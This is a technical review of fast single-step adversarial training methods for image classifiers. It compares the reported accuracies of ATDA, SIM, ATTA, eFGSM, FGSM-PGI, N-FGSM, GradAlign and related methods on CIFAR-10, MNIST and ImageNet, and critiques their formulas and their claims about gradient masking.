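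On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, ATDA reached 58.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.5% for plain FGSM training. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, the figures were 68.6% and 7.4%. When Liu and colleagues doubled ε on both datasets, ATDA fell to 8.02% on CIFAR-10 and 25.81% on Fashion-MNIST under BIM. They call the original evaluation misleading because even plain FGSM training resists multi-step attacks at 4/255. That criticism fits CIFAR-10 better than Fashion-MNIST, where plain FGSM training failed at the smaller ε but ATDA did not.

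ATDA's robustness also depended on the learning rate. At a lower rate, its accuracy on MNIST fell from 73.97% to 19.91% under an attack with 30 steps of size ε/30, and from 54.75% to 1.23% when the attack used a random start. Its accuracy under FGSM rose slightly. SIM's accuracy under BIM(10,40) rose from 89.93% to 92.55% at the lower rate.

Liu and colleagues argue that the fault must lie in ATDA's loss, because a lower learning rate should lead to an equally good or better minimum. A lower rate can also lead a network to a different minimum, which weakens this argument. But the loss does allow the same degenerate minima as plain FGSM training, because every term depends only on the scores at the clean image and at the FGSM point.

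In a third test, Liu and colleagues added ATDA's extra terms to BIM training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy under BIM stayed the same or fell slightly, and accuracy under PGD dropped once λ reached 0.15. Song and colleagues had run a similar test with PGD training, in which accuracy under PGD fell by 1 point on Fashion-MNIST but rose from 53.0% to 60.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.0% to 30.9% on CIFAR-100, both at ε = 4/255. The extra terms may therefore help on some data when the attack is already strong, but they are a poor substitute for a strong attack.

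### Random crops and flips

SIM's update relies on each image looking the same in every epoch, which is usually the case with MNIST. For CIFAR-10, developers normally pad each image by four pixels on every side, cut out a random 32 × 32 window and flip half of the results from left to right. This data augmentation reduces overfitting, but it gives each image 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible versions, so the network rarely sees the same one in two successive epochs.

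When the crop window moves between epochs, a stored perturbation lands on the wrong pixels. Suppose one epoch cuts the window 3 rows down and 5 columns across the padded image. The pixel in row 10, column 12 of the padded image appears in row 7, column 7 of the window, and the attack computes a change for it there. If the next epoch cuts the window 6 rows down and 1 column across, row 7, column 7 holds the pixel from row 13, column 8. Adding the old perturbation without realigning it changes that pixel in a direction computed for a different one, so the perturbation is little better than noise.

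ATTA solves this by storing the perturbations on the padded images. In each epoch, it crops and flips the clean padded image and its perturbed copy in the same way, and records the crop and flip. It attacks the perturbed crop, keeping the result within ε of the clean crop, and trains on it. It then reverses the flip and puts the new perturbation back where the crop came from on the padded image. Zheng and colleagues call this inverse data augmentation. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with one attack step per epoch.

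| Training images | Stored perturbations | Clean | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crops or flips | Reused directly | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Crops and flips | Reused directly | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Crops and flips | Realigned | 85.71% | 50.96% |

Realignment added 8.4 points of robust accuracy. The high clean accuracy in the second row indicates a weak attack, since the network was training on images closer to noisy than adversarial. Dropping the crops and flips keeps the perturbations aligned but lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

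In this experiment, ATTA took steps of about half the budget and reset every ten epochs, almost the same schedule as SIM(2,10). The resets discard the early perturbations, which soon become useless because the weights change so fast at the start of training. Unlike SIM, ATTA starts each cycle from a small random perturbation and trains only on the attacked images. Its 50.96% is well above SIM's 43.69%, but ATTA used a much wider network, so realignment may account for only part of the difference.

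In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, PGD-10 training took 2,027 minutes and reached 47.07% accuracy under a PGD-20 attack. ATTA took 134 minutes, about a fifteenth of the time. Training with a one-step PGD attack took 435 minutes, so using fewer attack steps accounts for a factor of about 4.7. The remaining factor of 3.2 must come from other differences, such as ATTA's short schedule of 40 epochs, which may also have helped its accuracy by limiting robust overfitting.

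ATTA also lost its lead over PGD-10 with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training whose loss penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. PGD-10 training reached 56.6%, while ATTA reached 54.5% with one step per epoch and 56.4% with three. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, Zheng and colleagues used two steps per epoch. Robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 43.5%, about the same as for Free training, but clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower.

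## How does eFGSM change the FGSM step?

Enhanced FGSM, or eFGSM, keeps a running tally of the signs of each pixel's perturbations in earlier epochs, whereas SIM stores only the latest perturbation of each image. Each attack first steps in the direction given by the tally, then steps towards the nearest class boundary. Chen and Lee (2020) introduced eFGSM in *Towards Fast and Robust Adversarial Training for Image Classification*. They used it alongside a second trained network, called a reconstructor, which accounts for part of their best result.

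### A start from accumulated signs

The program keeps a number Γ for every pixel value of every training image. After the attack in epoch j, it makes the update

$$\Gamma^{j+1} = 0.95\,\Gamma^{j} + \mathrm{sign}(x_{\text{adv}} - x)$$

Each sign therefore counts for 5% less with every epoch. If a pixel's perturbation is positive every time, Γ approaches 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. From that limit, n epochs of negative perturbations bring Γ to 40 × 0.95ⁿ − 20. This is 0.5 after 13 epochs and −0.5 after 14, so it takes 14 opposing epochs to change the sign of Γ.

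| Epochs with the same sign | Γ | Opposing epochs needed to flip it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 7 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 10 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 13 |
| No limit | 20.0 | 14 |

Chen and Lee compare this to bagging, which combines the predictions of many weak models, except that here the models are earlier versions of the same network. They did not test whether the slow response helps against catastrophic overfitting, but it could, because gradients that become distorted within one epoch cannot immediately change where the next attack starts.

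The printed formula for the starting point is

$$x_{\text{start}} = P_{[0,1]}\big(x + P_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}(\kappa\,\mathrm{sign}(\Gamma))\big),\qquad \kappa \sim \mathcal N\big(\mathrm{sign}(\Gamma)\,\varepsilon,\ \sigma^2\big)$$

P clips a value to the range in its subscript, and κ is a random step size drawn from a Gaussian distribution. As printed, the formula applies sign(Γ) twice, so the signs cancel. When Γ is negative, κ averages −ε, and multiplying it by −1 gives +ε. Every pixel would therefore become brighter by about ε, whatever its history. Chen and Lee almost certainly meant to apply the sign once, since they describe Γ as a hint about the gradient.

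With that correction, about half of the random steps exceed ε, and clipping reduces them to ε. If σ is small, the others fall short of ε by 0.8σ on average, so the start is close to a full FGSM step but varies somewhat between epochs. PGD's random start also varies, but it doesn't use earlier gradients.

### A step towards the nearest class boundary

The second stage borrows a distance estimate from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Suppose the class scores were linear in the pixels. Moving every pixel by r in the most damaging direction would then reduce the lead of the true class t over class i by r‖∇z_t − ∇z_i‖₁. The lead disappears when r equals the lead divided by this norm. The smallest such value over all the wrong classes is the linearised ℓ∞ distance to the nearest boundary:

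$$\Delta = \min_{i\neq t}\frac{|z_t - z_i|}{\|\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_i\|_1}$$

If the true class leads another class by 2 and the gradient norm is 100, the boundary between them is 0.02 away. This is about 5/255, inside the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031). A third class might trail by only 1.5 but have a gradient norm of 40, which puts its boundary 0.0375 away, outside the budget. So the nearest boundary does not always belong to the class with the second-highest score. In the earlier logistic regression example, the score was 0.3 and its gradient had a norm of 3.5, so the boundary was 0.086 away, and FGSM flipped the label with ε = 0.1.

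DeepFool repeats this calculation at each new point until the predicted class changes, then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. eFGSM takes a single step of this kind:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = P_{[0,1]}\big(x_{\text{start}} + \Delta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla Z(x_{\text{start}}))\big)$$

Z is the vector of all class scores, so it has a separate gradient for each class. DeepFool steps along sign(∇z_i − ∇z_t) for the nearest class i, and eFGSM presumably does the same.

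The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of these same differences, weighted by the probability of each wrong class, so Chen and Lee's claim that FGSM's direction ignores the relations between classes is too strong. When one wrong class is both the nearest and much more likely than the others, FGSM and the second stage of eFGSM move most pixels the same way. They differ more when several wrong classes have substantial probability. The step length also differs, since FGSM always moves by ε, while eFGSM moves further when the boundary is further away.

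The published formula clips the result to valid pixel values but does not project it back to within ε of the original image. A pixel already 0.031 above its original value that moves up another 0.02 ends up 0.051 away, or 13/255. The excess is largest for images that the network classifies with a large margin, because their Δ is largest. If the program does project, pixels already at the limit cannot move further out, so the second step changes only pixels that started short of the limit or that move back toward their original values.

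The update of Γ has a related problem, because the formula uses the sign of the whole perturbation. Suppose a pixel's perturbation starts at +0.031 and the second step lowers it by 0.02. It ends at +0.011, so Γ gets another plus sign even though the current gradient pointed down. Early signs could then persist for the rest of training. Chen and Lee describe Γ in their text as a sum of gradient signs, which would avoid this problem but doesn't match their formula.

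The formula for Δ also needs the gradient of every class score, which means ten gradients for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Chen and Lee say they reuse the backward pass of training, as Free training does, but an ordinary backward pass gives only the gradient of the loss, not a separate gradient for each class. To be a single-step attack, eFGSM has to use a shortcut, such as considering only the class with the second-highest score.

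Random crops and flips would also misplace each pixel's history, as they do in SIM, and Chen and Lee do not describe any realignment.

### Detecting a collapse with Δ

The attack already computes Δ, so training can also use it to measure robustness without running PGD as a separate check. An image counts as robust if Δ is greater than ε, meaning the estimated boundary lies outside the budget. If the share of robust images drops sharply in some epoch, training stops.

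Chen and Lee report that Δ was below ε for 43.12% of CIFAR-10 images and 14.7% of MNIST images, which implies a robust accuracy of 56.9% and 85.3% respectively. Accuracy under their strongest attack was 46.06% on CIFAR-10 and 92.37% on MNIST, so the estimate was 11 points too high on CIFAR-10 and 7 points lower than the attack result on MNIST. The true boundary can be nearer or further away than its linear approximation, so the estimate is not a bound, although Chen and Lee call it a better bound than standard PGD gives.

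A moderate error would not matter if the estimate fell reliably when robustness collapsed, but this is doubtful because a collapse is also a loss of linearity. In the earlier one-dimensional example of gradient masking, the slope at the clean input changed from −1 to +1. Δ depends on the slope's size, not its sign, so an estimate from that point would have stayed the same while the attack stopped working. Measuring at the accumulated start instead of the clean image may help. Chen and Lee do not report a run in which the detector caught a collapse.

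### The reconstructor

The reconstructor is a second network that receives the classifier's output probabilities for an attacked image and tries to reproduce the clean image from them. Chen and Lee train the two networks together on the loss

$$L = L_R + \lambda L_C$$

L_R measures the error in the reconstructed image, and L_C is the classification loss on the attacked image. The reconstructor is discarded after training, so it adds no computation when the classifier is in use.

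The idea comes from denoising autoencoders, which learn to recover clean data from noisy data. Chen and Lee attribute part of classifiers' vulnerability to one-hot labels, which assign a probability of 1 to the true class and 0 to all the others. With these labels, every pair of classes is equally different, even though a handwritten 0 looks more like a 6 than a 7. An almost one-hot output also gives the reconstructor only the class, which many different images share. Chen and Lee therefore use label smoothing, which lets the classifier's output show which other classes an image resembles.

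### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and Lee tested their networks at ε = 8/255 with three attacks. Two were PGD-20 with a step size of 2/255. One of these used the cross-entropy loss, and the other used a margin loss, which compares the score of the true class with the highest score among the wrong classes. The third attack, adaptive PGD, takes 100 steps and searches for the best step size at each one.

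| Training | Clean | PGD-20, cross-entropy | PGD-20, margin loss | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eFGSM alone | 87.05% | 62.22% | 56.32% | 40.21% |
| Reconstructor alone | 90.05% | 41.20% | 43.59% | 0.07% |
| eFGSM and reconstructor | 88.01% | 65.36% | 65.21% | 46.06% |
| eFGSM and reconstructor, no label smoothing | 86.67% | 41.39% | 43.61% | 31.43% |

eFGSM alone reaches 40.21%. The headline result of 46.06% includes a gain of 5.9 points from the reconstructor. On MNIST, the reconstructor raised accuracy under adaptive PGD from 90.05% to 92.37%.

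The gain depends on λ. Chen and Lee tried five values on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under adaptive PGD was 36.89% at λ = 1, 39.82% at 0.5, 44.03% at 0.1, 46.06% at 0.05 and 38.51% at 0.01. Only two of the five values gave higher accuracy than eFGSM alone. Chen and Lee appear to have chosen λ using the same accuracy they report, which tends to make the best value look slightly better than it is.

Label smoothing contributed more than the reconstructor. Removing label smoothing lowered accuracy under adaptive PGD by 14.6 points, to well below the result for eFGSM alone, which presumably used smoothed labels too. On MNIST, the difference was only 1.7 points.

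eFGSM can also supply the attack for other training losses. With TRADES, it reached 48.05% on CIFAR-10 at about 250 seconds per epoch. Chen and Lee give ordinary TRADES training 1,526 seconds per epoch and a robust accuracy of 52.76% in one place and 54.02% in another. The combination is therefore about six times faster per epoch and 5 to 6 points less robust.

### How much of the speed comes from eFGSM?

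Chen and Lee describe their method as four to five times faster than Free training, which they consider the previously fastest method. In the table, the number of epochs is the total time divided by the time per epoch, and robust accuracy is measured under adaptive PGD.

| CIFAR-10 training | Network parameters | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total seconds | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
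| eFGSM and reconstructor | 6.7 million | 141.9 | 50 | 7,095 | 46.06% |
| Free (m = 8) | about 46 million | 183 | 159 | 29,120 | 43.80% |
| PGD-10 | about 46 million | 1,351 | 178 | 240,177 | 44.04% |
| TRADES | about 46 million | 1,526 | 78 | 118,560 | 52.76% |

eFGSM finished 4.1 times sooner than Free training, but most of this came from running fewer than a third as many epochs. Each epoch was only 1.3 times faster, on a classifier about a seventh of the size. The reconstructor added 5.1 million parameters during training, which still leaves the two networks together at about a quarter of the size of the others. At equal size, an epoch of eFGSM would probably take longer than an epoch of Free training.

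On MNIST, an epoch took 6.7 seconds with eFGSM and 2.6 seconds with Free training, but eFGSM finished first because it ran for 40 epochs, while Free training ran for 550.

Reaching 46% with a small classifier is useful in itself, since a small classifier also takes less computation to run. But the comparison cannot show that the attack is faster. Chen and Lee's own run took almost two hours, and they leave Wong and colleagues' six-minute FGSM training out of their timings, although they cite it.

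### Does the trained network mask its gradients?

Chen and Lee conclude that their network does not mask its gradients, based on the five signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues list. Accuracy under PGD levelled off as the number of steps grew and fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew. Attacks transferred from three other networks were weaker than white-box PGD, leaving accuracy between 72.0% and 85.0%.

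In their other results, however, the reconstructor without adversarial training kept 41.20% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 0.07% under adaptive PGD. Something in that setup made standard PGD fail on about four images in ten without making the network robust. Adding eFGSM did improve accuracy under adaptive PGD, the stronger attack, but accuracy was still 19 points higher under PGD-20. The difference was less than 2 points for networks trained with PGD. Mądry and colleagues' network had 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20, and Chen and Lee measured 44.04% under adaptive PGD for a similarly trained network.

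Label smoothing appears to be part of the cause. It raised accuracy by 24 points under PGD-20 but by less than 15 under adaptive PGD, widening the gap between the two attacks from 10 points to 19. Chen's doctoral thesis, *Improving Adversarial Resilience and Efficiency in Computer Vision Models* (2025), follows its section on eFGSM with a later training method, described in its title as free of gradient masking, and also cites work on gradient masking caused by label smoothing.

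The most damaging evidence comes from the 2020 paper itself, where Chen and Lee write that if they strengthen PGD with several random restarts, "robust accuracy will be zero eventually". They give no figures and do not state the perturbation budget. If they mean the usual 8/255, the network has no robustness on CIFAR-10, and 46.06% measures only how often one attack fails.

The remark directly follows a test with growing budgets, so Chen and Lee may be referring only to very large budgets. In that test, accuracy did not reach zero even when ε was above 200 on the 0–255 scale. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the attack must have failed on the images that were still classified correctly. Such failures are one of the five signs of masking. Either way, the remark weakens the no-masking claim, which still needs to be tested at 8/255 with AutoAttack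 or with PGD and many restarts.

### Two results for Free training on MNIST

Chen and Lee report that Free training reached 87.62% accuracy on MNIST under adaptive PGD. In the SIM paper, Liu and colleagues report 0.70% for the same method under PGD with 40 steps. Both papers used ε = 0.3, and both networks classified about 99% of clean digits correctly.

| Setting | Chen and Lee | Liu and colleagues |
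|---|---|---|
| Step size in training | 0.01 | 0.3 (the full ε) |
| Replays of each batch (m) | 15 | 10 |
| Test attack | Adaptive PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 40 steps of 0.03 |
| Accuracy under attack | 87.62% | 0.70% |

The test attack is unlikely to explain the difference, because accuracy was higher under the attack with more steps and a searched step size. The most likely cause is the training step size, which differed by a factor of 30. If the perturbation starts at zero and each step is 0.3, a pixel can only change by −0.3, 0 or +0.3, apart from clipping to valid pixel values. With steps of 0.01, 15 replays move a pixel by at most 0.15. Free training carries the perturbation over to the next batch, so the perturbation can still reach the full 0.3, although part of it then comes from other images.

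Liu and colleagues also blame the full-size steps, and Chen and Lee remark that Free training would fail to converge on MNIST with a larger step. Full-size steps do work on CIFAR-10, where ε is about a tenth as large and a linear approximation has to hold over a shorter distance. The two studies also used different code and may have used different networks, so settling the question still requires a run that changes only the step size.

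The choice of step size affects how large SIM's advantage over Free training appears. SIM led by 91 points on MNIST in Liu and colleagues' tests, but its lead would be about 5 points against a Free network as robust as Chen and Lee's.

### FGSM-PGI and FGSM-MEP

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, also start each attack from earlier perturbations. They noticed that random starts only delayed catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, while training with PGD-2 avoided it for all 110 epochs. PGD-2 is FGSM from a start that is already adversarial, but finding that start takes an extra gradient. Stored perturbations offer such a start without one. They call this approach FGSM-PGI, for prior-guided initialisation, and tested three versions:

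- FGSM-BP starts from the perturbations of the previous batch, which belong to different images.
- FGSM-EP starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch.
- FGSM-MEP also keeps a decaying sum of each image's gradient signs, much like Γ.

With η_t for the start in epoch t and g_c for the sign of the gradient at x + η_t, FGSM-MEP computes

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + g_c,\qquad \delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}(\eta_t + \alpha\,g_c),\qquad \eta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

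The network trains on x + δ_{t+1}, and the next epoch starts from η_{t+1}. Unlike the printed version of eFGSM, this version clips the final perturbation to the budget.

FGSM-MEP uses a decay factor μ of 0.3, compared with 0.95 in eFGSM. With μ = 0.3, past signs can add up to at most 0.3/(1 − 0.3) = 0.43, while the current sign always counts for 1. Past signs can therefore never reverse the current one, so sign(g_{t+1}) equals g_c wherever the gradient is not exactly zero, and η_{t+1} equals δ_{t+1}. As printed, FGSM-MEP is then the same method as FGSM-EP, and this would be true for any μ below 0.5. In eFGSM, past signs can add up to 19, so they can easily outweigh the current one.

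*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization* nevertheless reports that FGSM-MEP was about one point more robust than FGSM-EP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) says FGSM-MEP makes fuller use of each image's gradient history, but the formulas cannot produce that benefit at μ = 0.3. The difference in robustness may come from chance or from details outside the formulas, such as the periodic resets that *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) mentions.

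FGSM-PGI also adds a penalty to the loss to keep the network's outputs similar at x + δ and at the starting point x + η. The penalty is ten times the squared distance between the two outputs. The table shows its effect on AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the best checkpoint of each run.

| Start | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.07% | 46.80% |
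| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 43.30% | 47.47% |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 43.39% | 47.94% |
| Sum over epochs (FGSM-MEP) | 43.99% | 49.00% |

Without the penalty, the network with random starts ended training with 0% robust accuracy, while all three versions with stored perturbations stayed robust. Reusing perturbations therefore helps prevent collapse. But the penalty also prevented collapse with random starts and raised accuracy by 9.7 points. With the penalty, stored perturbations added only 0.7 to 2.2 points.

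Without the penalty, reusing perturbations from unrelated images worked almost as well as reusing the image's own. An earlier perturbation may therefore be useful mainly because its structure harms many images, rather than because it records the history of one.

Jia and colleagues also offer a proof that their start gives faster convergence than a random one. The proof assumes that the new perturbation lies within an ℓ2 distance of ε from its start. A signed step of size α can move the perturbation by α√d, which is about 55α on a CIFAR-10 image, so the assumption fails for steps of ordinary size. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the proof is.

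FGSM-MEP trained in 73 minutes and reached 49.00%, while PGD training took 265 minutes and reached 48.68%. Pan and Yao later tested FGSM-PGI under common settings, and it reached 49.89% under AutoAttack in 2,647 seconds. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% in 7,027 seconds, and its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher.

FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP need too much memory for ImageNet, so Jia and colleagues used FGSM-BP instead. At ε = 8/255, it had 14.33% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 12.92% for Free training, and took half as long to train. Accuracy fell to 0% for FGSM with random starts.

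Starting the attack from stored perturbations does not prevent collapse at every perturbation budget. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* notes that FGSM-MEP cannot repair the attack once it stops working. When Zhao and colleagues trained with FGSM-MEP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, all three runs collapsed and ended with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their penalty on outlier weights raised the final accuracy to 22.2%.

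## Which changes to the single step keep training stable?

Most remedies for catastrophic overfitting still compute one attack gradient per image but change either the attack's starting point, the loss, or the distance each pixel moves. Most of them work at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so larger budgets are a better test. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) compared them by training a PreActResNet-18 with each method at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. The table gives accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, averaged over three runs. Its last column gives the smallest budget at which at least one run collapsed.

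| Change | Method | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Collapse from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FGSM | 86.41% | 0.00% | 77.14% | 0.00% | 8/255 |
| Start | RS-FGSM | 84.05% | 46.08% | 76.66% | 0.00% | 10/255 |
| Start | N-FGSM | 80.58% | 48.12% | 63.18% | 27.67% | – |
| Loss | GradAlign | 81.90% | 48.14% | 61.30% | 26.64% | – |
| Loss | GAT | 76.75% | 50.98% | 82.17% | 1.25% | 12/255 |
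| Step size | Kim et al. | 89.02% | 33.01% | 90.45% | 1.88% | gradual decline |
| Step size | ZeroGrad | 82.62% | 47.08% | 75.42% | 13.06% | – |
| Step size | MultiGrad | 82.33% | 47.29% | 71.42% | 16.35% | 14/255 |
| Second step | PGD-2 | 81.41% | 49.58% | 64.81% | 9.60% | 14/255 |
| Ten steps | PGD-10 | 80.71% | 51.33% | 62.11% | 32.22% | – |

N-FGSM and GradAlign prevented the collapse at every budget. RS-FGSM, GAT, MultiGrad and a second attack step only delayed it. ZeroGrad never collapsed, but at 16/255 it was less than half as robust as N-FGSM. At 24/255, N-FGSM still did not collapse, but its clean accuracy was 40.2% and its accuracy under PGD was 15.3%.

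In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, an ordinary network of the same type reached 92.94% clean accuracy. Training at 8/255 lowers this by about 9 points with RS-FGSM, 10 with ZeroGrad, 11 with GradAlign, 12 with N-FGSM and 16 with GAT. At 16/255, N-FGSM lowers it by 30 points and GradAlign by 32. Multi-step PGD-10 training lowers it by 12 and 31 points at the two budgets, so most of the loss comes from the budget rather than from using a single step. The networks with high clean accuracy at 16/255 have little or no robustness.

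### RS-FGSM and its limits

Most single-step attacks fit one formula:

$$\delta = \psi\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is the starting noise, α is the step size, and ψ either clips the result to the budget or leaves it alone. For plain FGSM, η is zero and α is ε. RS-FGSM, the version that Wong and colleagues trained in six minutes, works as follows:

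1. Draw η uniformly between −ε and ε for every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient at x + η.
3. Add a signed step of 1.25ε.
4. Clip the total perturbation to between −ε and ε.

The noise adds almost no computation.

With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, the step is 10. If the gradient at a pixel is positive, any random start above −2 ends at the limit of +8, which happens 62.5% of the time. Other starts end between +2 and +8. The final change to the pixel always has the same sign as the gradient, but its size varies.

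Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the benefit of the noise to shorter perturbations, over which a linear approximation is more accurate. The root-mean-square change per pixel is ε for FGSM and 0.89ε for RS-FGSM. FGSM was stable with a budget of 6/255 and collapsed at 8/255. RS-FGSM was stable with a budget of 8/255, where its root-mean-square change is 7.1/255, and collapsed at 10/255, where it is 8.9/255. A common limit on this change, somewhere between 7.1/255 and 8/255, would explain both results. On this account, the noise can only slightly raise the budget at which training collapses.

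Teymourian and colleagues instead emphasise variety in the size of the perturbation. They took a network that had collapsed during FGSM training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to handle particular step sizes. A random start varies the size of each pixel's change, so training also covers some of the sizes that would otherwise fool the network.

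That variety does not grow in proportion to the budget ε. The noise, the step and the clipping limit in RS-FGSM all scale with ε, so 62.5% of pixels end exactly at the limit whatever the budget. However, the loss can curve more within a larger budget.

Stronger noise would not help as long as the attack clips the result. Clipping already removes about a third of RS-FGSM's step, leaving 6.9 of the 10 levels on average. With noise of up to 16 levels and a step of 8, clipping would remove half the step on average and leave a quarter of the pixels shifted in the direction opposite to the step. De Jorge and colleagues measured this effect and found that clipped perturbations became more like random noise as the noise grew.

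Even a perturbation size of 8/255 is close to the limit at which RS-FGSM trains stably. Teymourian and colleagues report a mean accuracy under AutoAttack of 14.15% on a ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 20.01. One run at 42.45% and two at zero would give exactly these figures. On a WideResNet-28, they report an accuracy of 0%.

### Stronger noise without clipping

N-FGSM draws noise from a range twice as wide, between −2ε and 2ε, takes a step of ε and does not clip the result to the budget:

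$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\eta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big),\qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-2\varepsilon,\,2\varepsilon]^d$$

de Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, like random crops and flips. The noisy image takes the place of the original, and the attack then moves at most ε from there. With ε = 8 and a positive gradient, a pixel ends between −8 and +24 from its original value. Half of the pixels end up outside the budget, and a quarter move against the gradient.

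The root-mean-square change is 1.53ε, or 12.2/255 at the usual budget. This is far above the limit that would explain the collapse of FGSM and RS-FGSM, so short perturbations cannot be the general reason why noise helps.

To separate the effects of noise, step size and clipping, de Jorge and colleagues varied all three at ε = 8/255:

| Noise range | Step | Clipped to the budget | Clean | Under PGD |
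|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±ε | 1.25ε | Yes (RS-FGSM) | 84.05% | 46.08% |
| ±ε | 1.25ε | No | 77.32% | 49.68% |
| ±0.5ε | 1.25ε | No | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| ±0.5ε | ε | No | 81.54% | 47.93% |
| ±ε | ε | No | 81.57% | 48.16% |
| ±2ε | ε | No (N-FGSM) | 80.58% | 48.12% |

The first two rows differ only in clipping. Removing it raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points, as one would expect from a stronger attack. Training collapsed in the third row because the noise was too weak for the longer step. The amount of noise barely mattered at this budget when the step was ε, so the evidence for strong noise comes from larger budgets and longer steps.

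Noise cannot replace the gradient, since networks trained on noisy images alone resisted only small perturbations. The shape of the noise made little difference, as Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly the same results.

It is less clear why strong noise prevents the collapse. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image and found it almost linear after N-FGSM training, much as after GradAlign training. They point to older theory that links training on noisy inputs to a penalty on how quickly the network's output changes with its input. This explanation is plausible, but the loss would also be nearly linear if the noise had prevented the collapse in some other way.

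N-FGSM's default settings did not work everywhere. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28 needed noise of up to 4ε, and some large budgets on SVHN required more noise or a shorter step. When de Jorge and colleagues trained for longer at 8/255, N-FGSM did not collapse, but its accuracy under PGD fell from a peak of 48.5% to 36.6% by the end because of ordinary robust overfitting.

On ImageNet at 6/255, plain FGSM's accuracy under PGD collapsed to 0.08%, while RS-FGSM reached 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen training collapse at this budget with random starts but not without them. The disagreement supports their suspicion that chance played a part. N-FGSM's small lead over RS-FGSM partly reflects a learning-rate schedule that de Jorge and colleagues found by accident while debugging, and that did not benefit the other two methods.

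### Penalising misaligned gradients

GradAlign leaves the attack alone and adds a term to the training loss:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)+\lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The cosine measures gradient alignment, which drops when training collapses, and η is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The term is zero when the two gradients point the same way, so it pushes the network towards a loss on which a single step works well. Minimising it requires differentiating through a gradient, and de Jorge and colleagues report that training takes three times as much compute in total as N-FGSM.

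Despite the extra computation, GradAlign gives almost the same result as N-FGSM. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.1% at 8/255 and 18.4% at 16/255, compared with 44.4% and 19.0% for N-FGSM.

GradAlign also depends heavily on the weight λ. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a λ of 0.2 prevented collapse over 30 epochs but not on a longer schedule, where de Jorge and colleagues had to raise it to 0.632. For a WideResNet-28 on SVHN, they found no competitive setting from 6/255 upwards, and some or all runs ended up predicting nearly the same class for every image. Teymourian and colleagues argue that the penalty is stricter than necessary, because it constrains the loss in random directions when only the attack's direction matters.

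ELLE (Rocamora et al., 2024) avoids differentiating through gradients. It picks two random points near the image and a third point on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and a linear interpolation of the losses at the other two. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues measured 83.7% clean accuracy and 40.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for ELLE, compared with 82.4% and 42.5% for GradAlign. ELLE took about twice as long to train as FGSM-like methods and used three times the memory.

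A third penalty, AAER, acts only on abnormal adversarial examples. Its weight is proportional to their share of the batch, so the penalty disappears if an attack produces none. This probably explains why adding AAER to N-FGSM, which was already stable on CIFAR-10, changed accuracy under AutoAttack there by only 0.01 points.

### Guiding the attack with the clean output

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, change the loss that the attack maximises. With p_j for the probability of class j and x̃ for the attacked image, guided adversarial training (GAT) uses

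$$\max_{j\ne y}p_j(\tilde x)-p_y(\tilde x)+\lambda\,\|p(\tilde x)-p(x)\|_2^2$$

The first two terms measure how far the strongest wrong class leads the true one. The third rewards any change in the output. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$2\lambda\sum_j\big(p_j(\tilde x)-p_j(x)\big)\,\nabla p_j(\tilde x)$$

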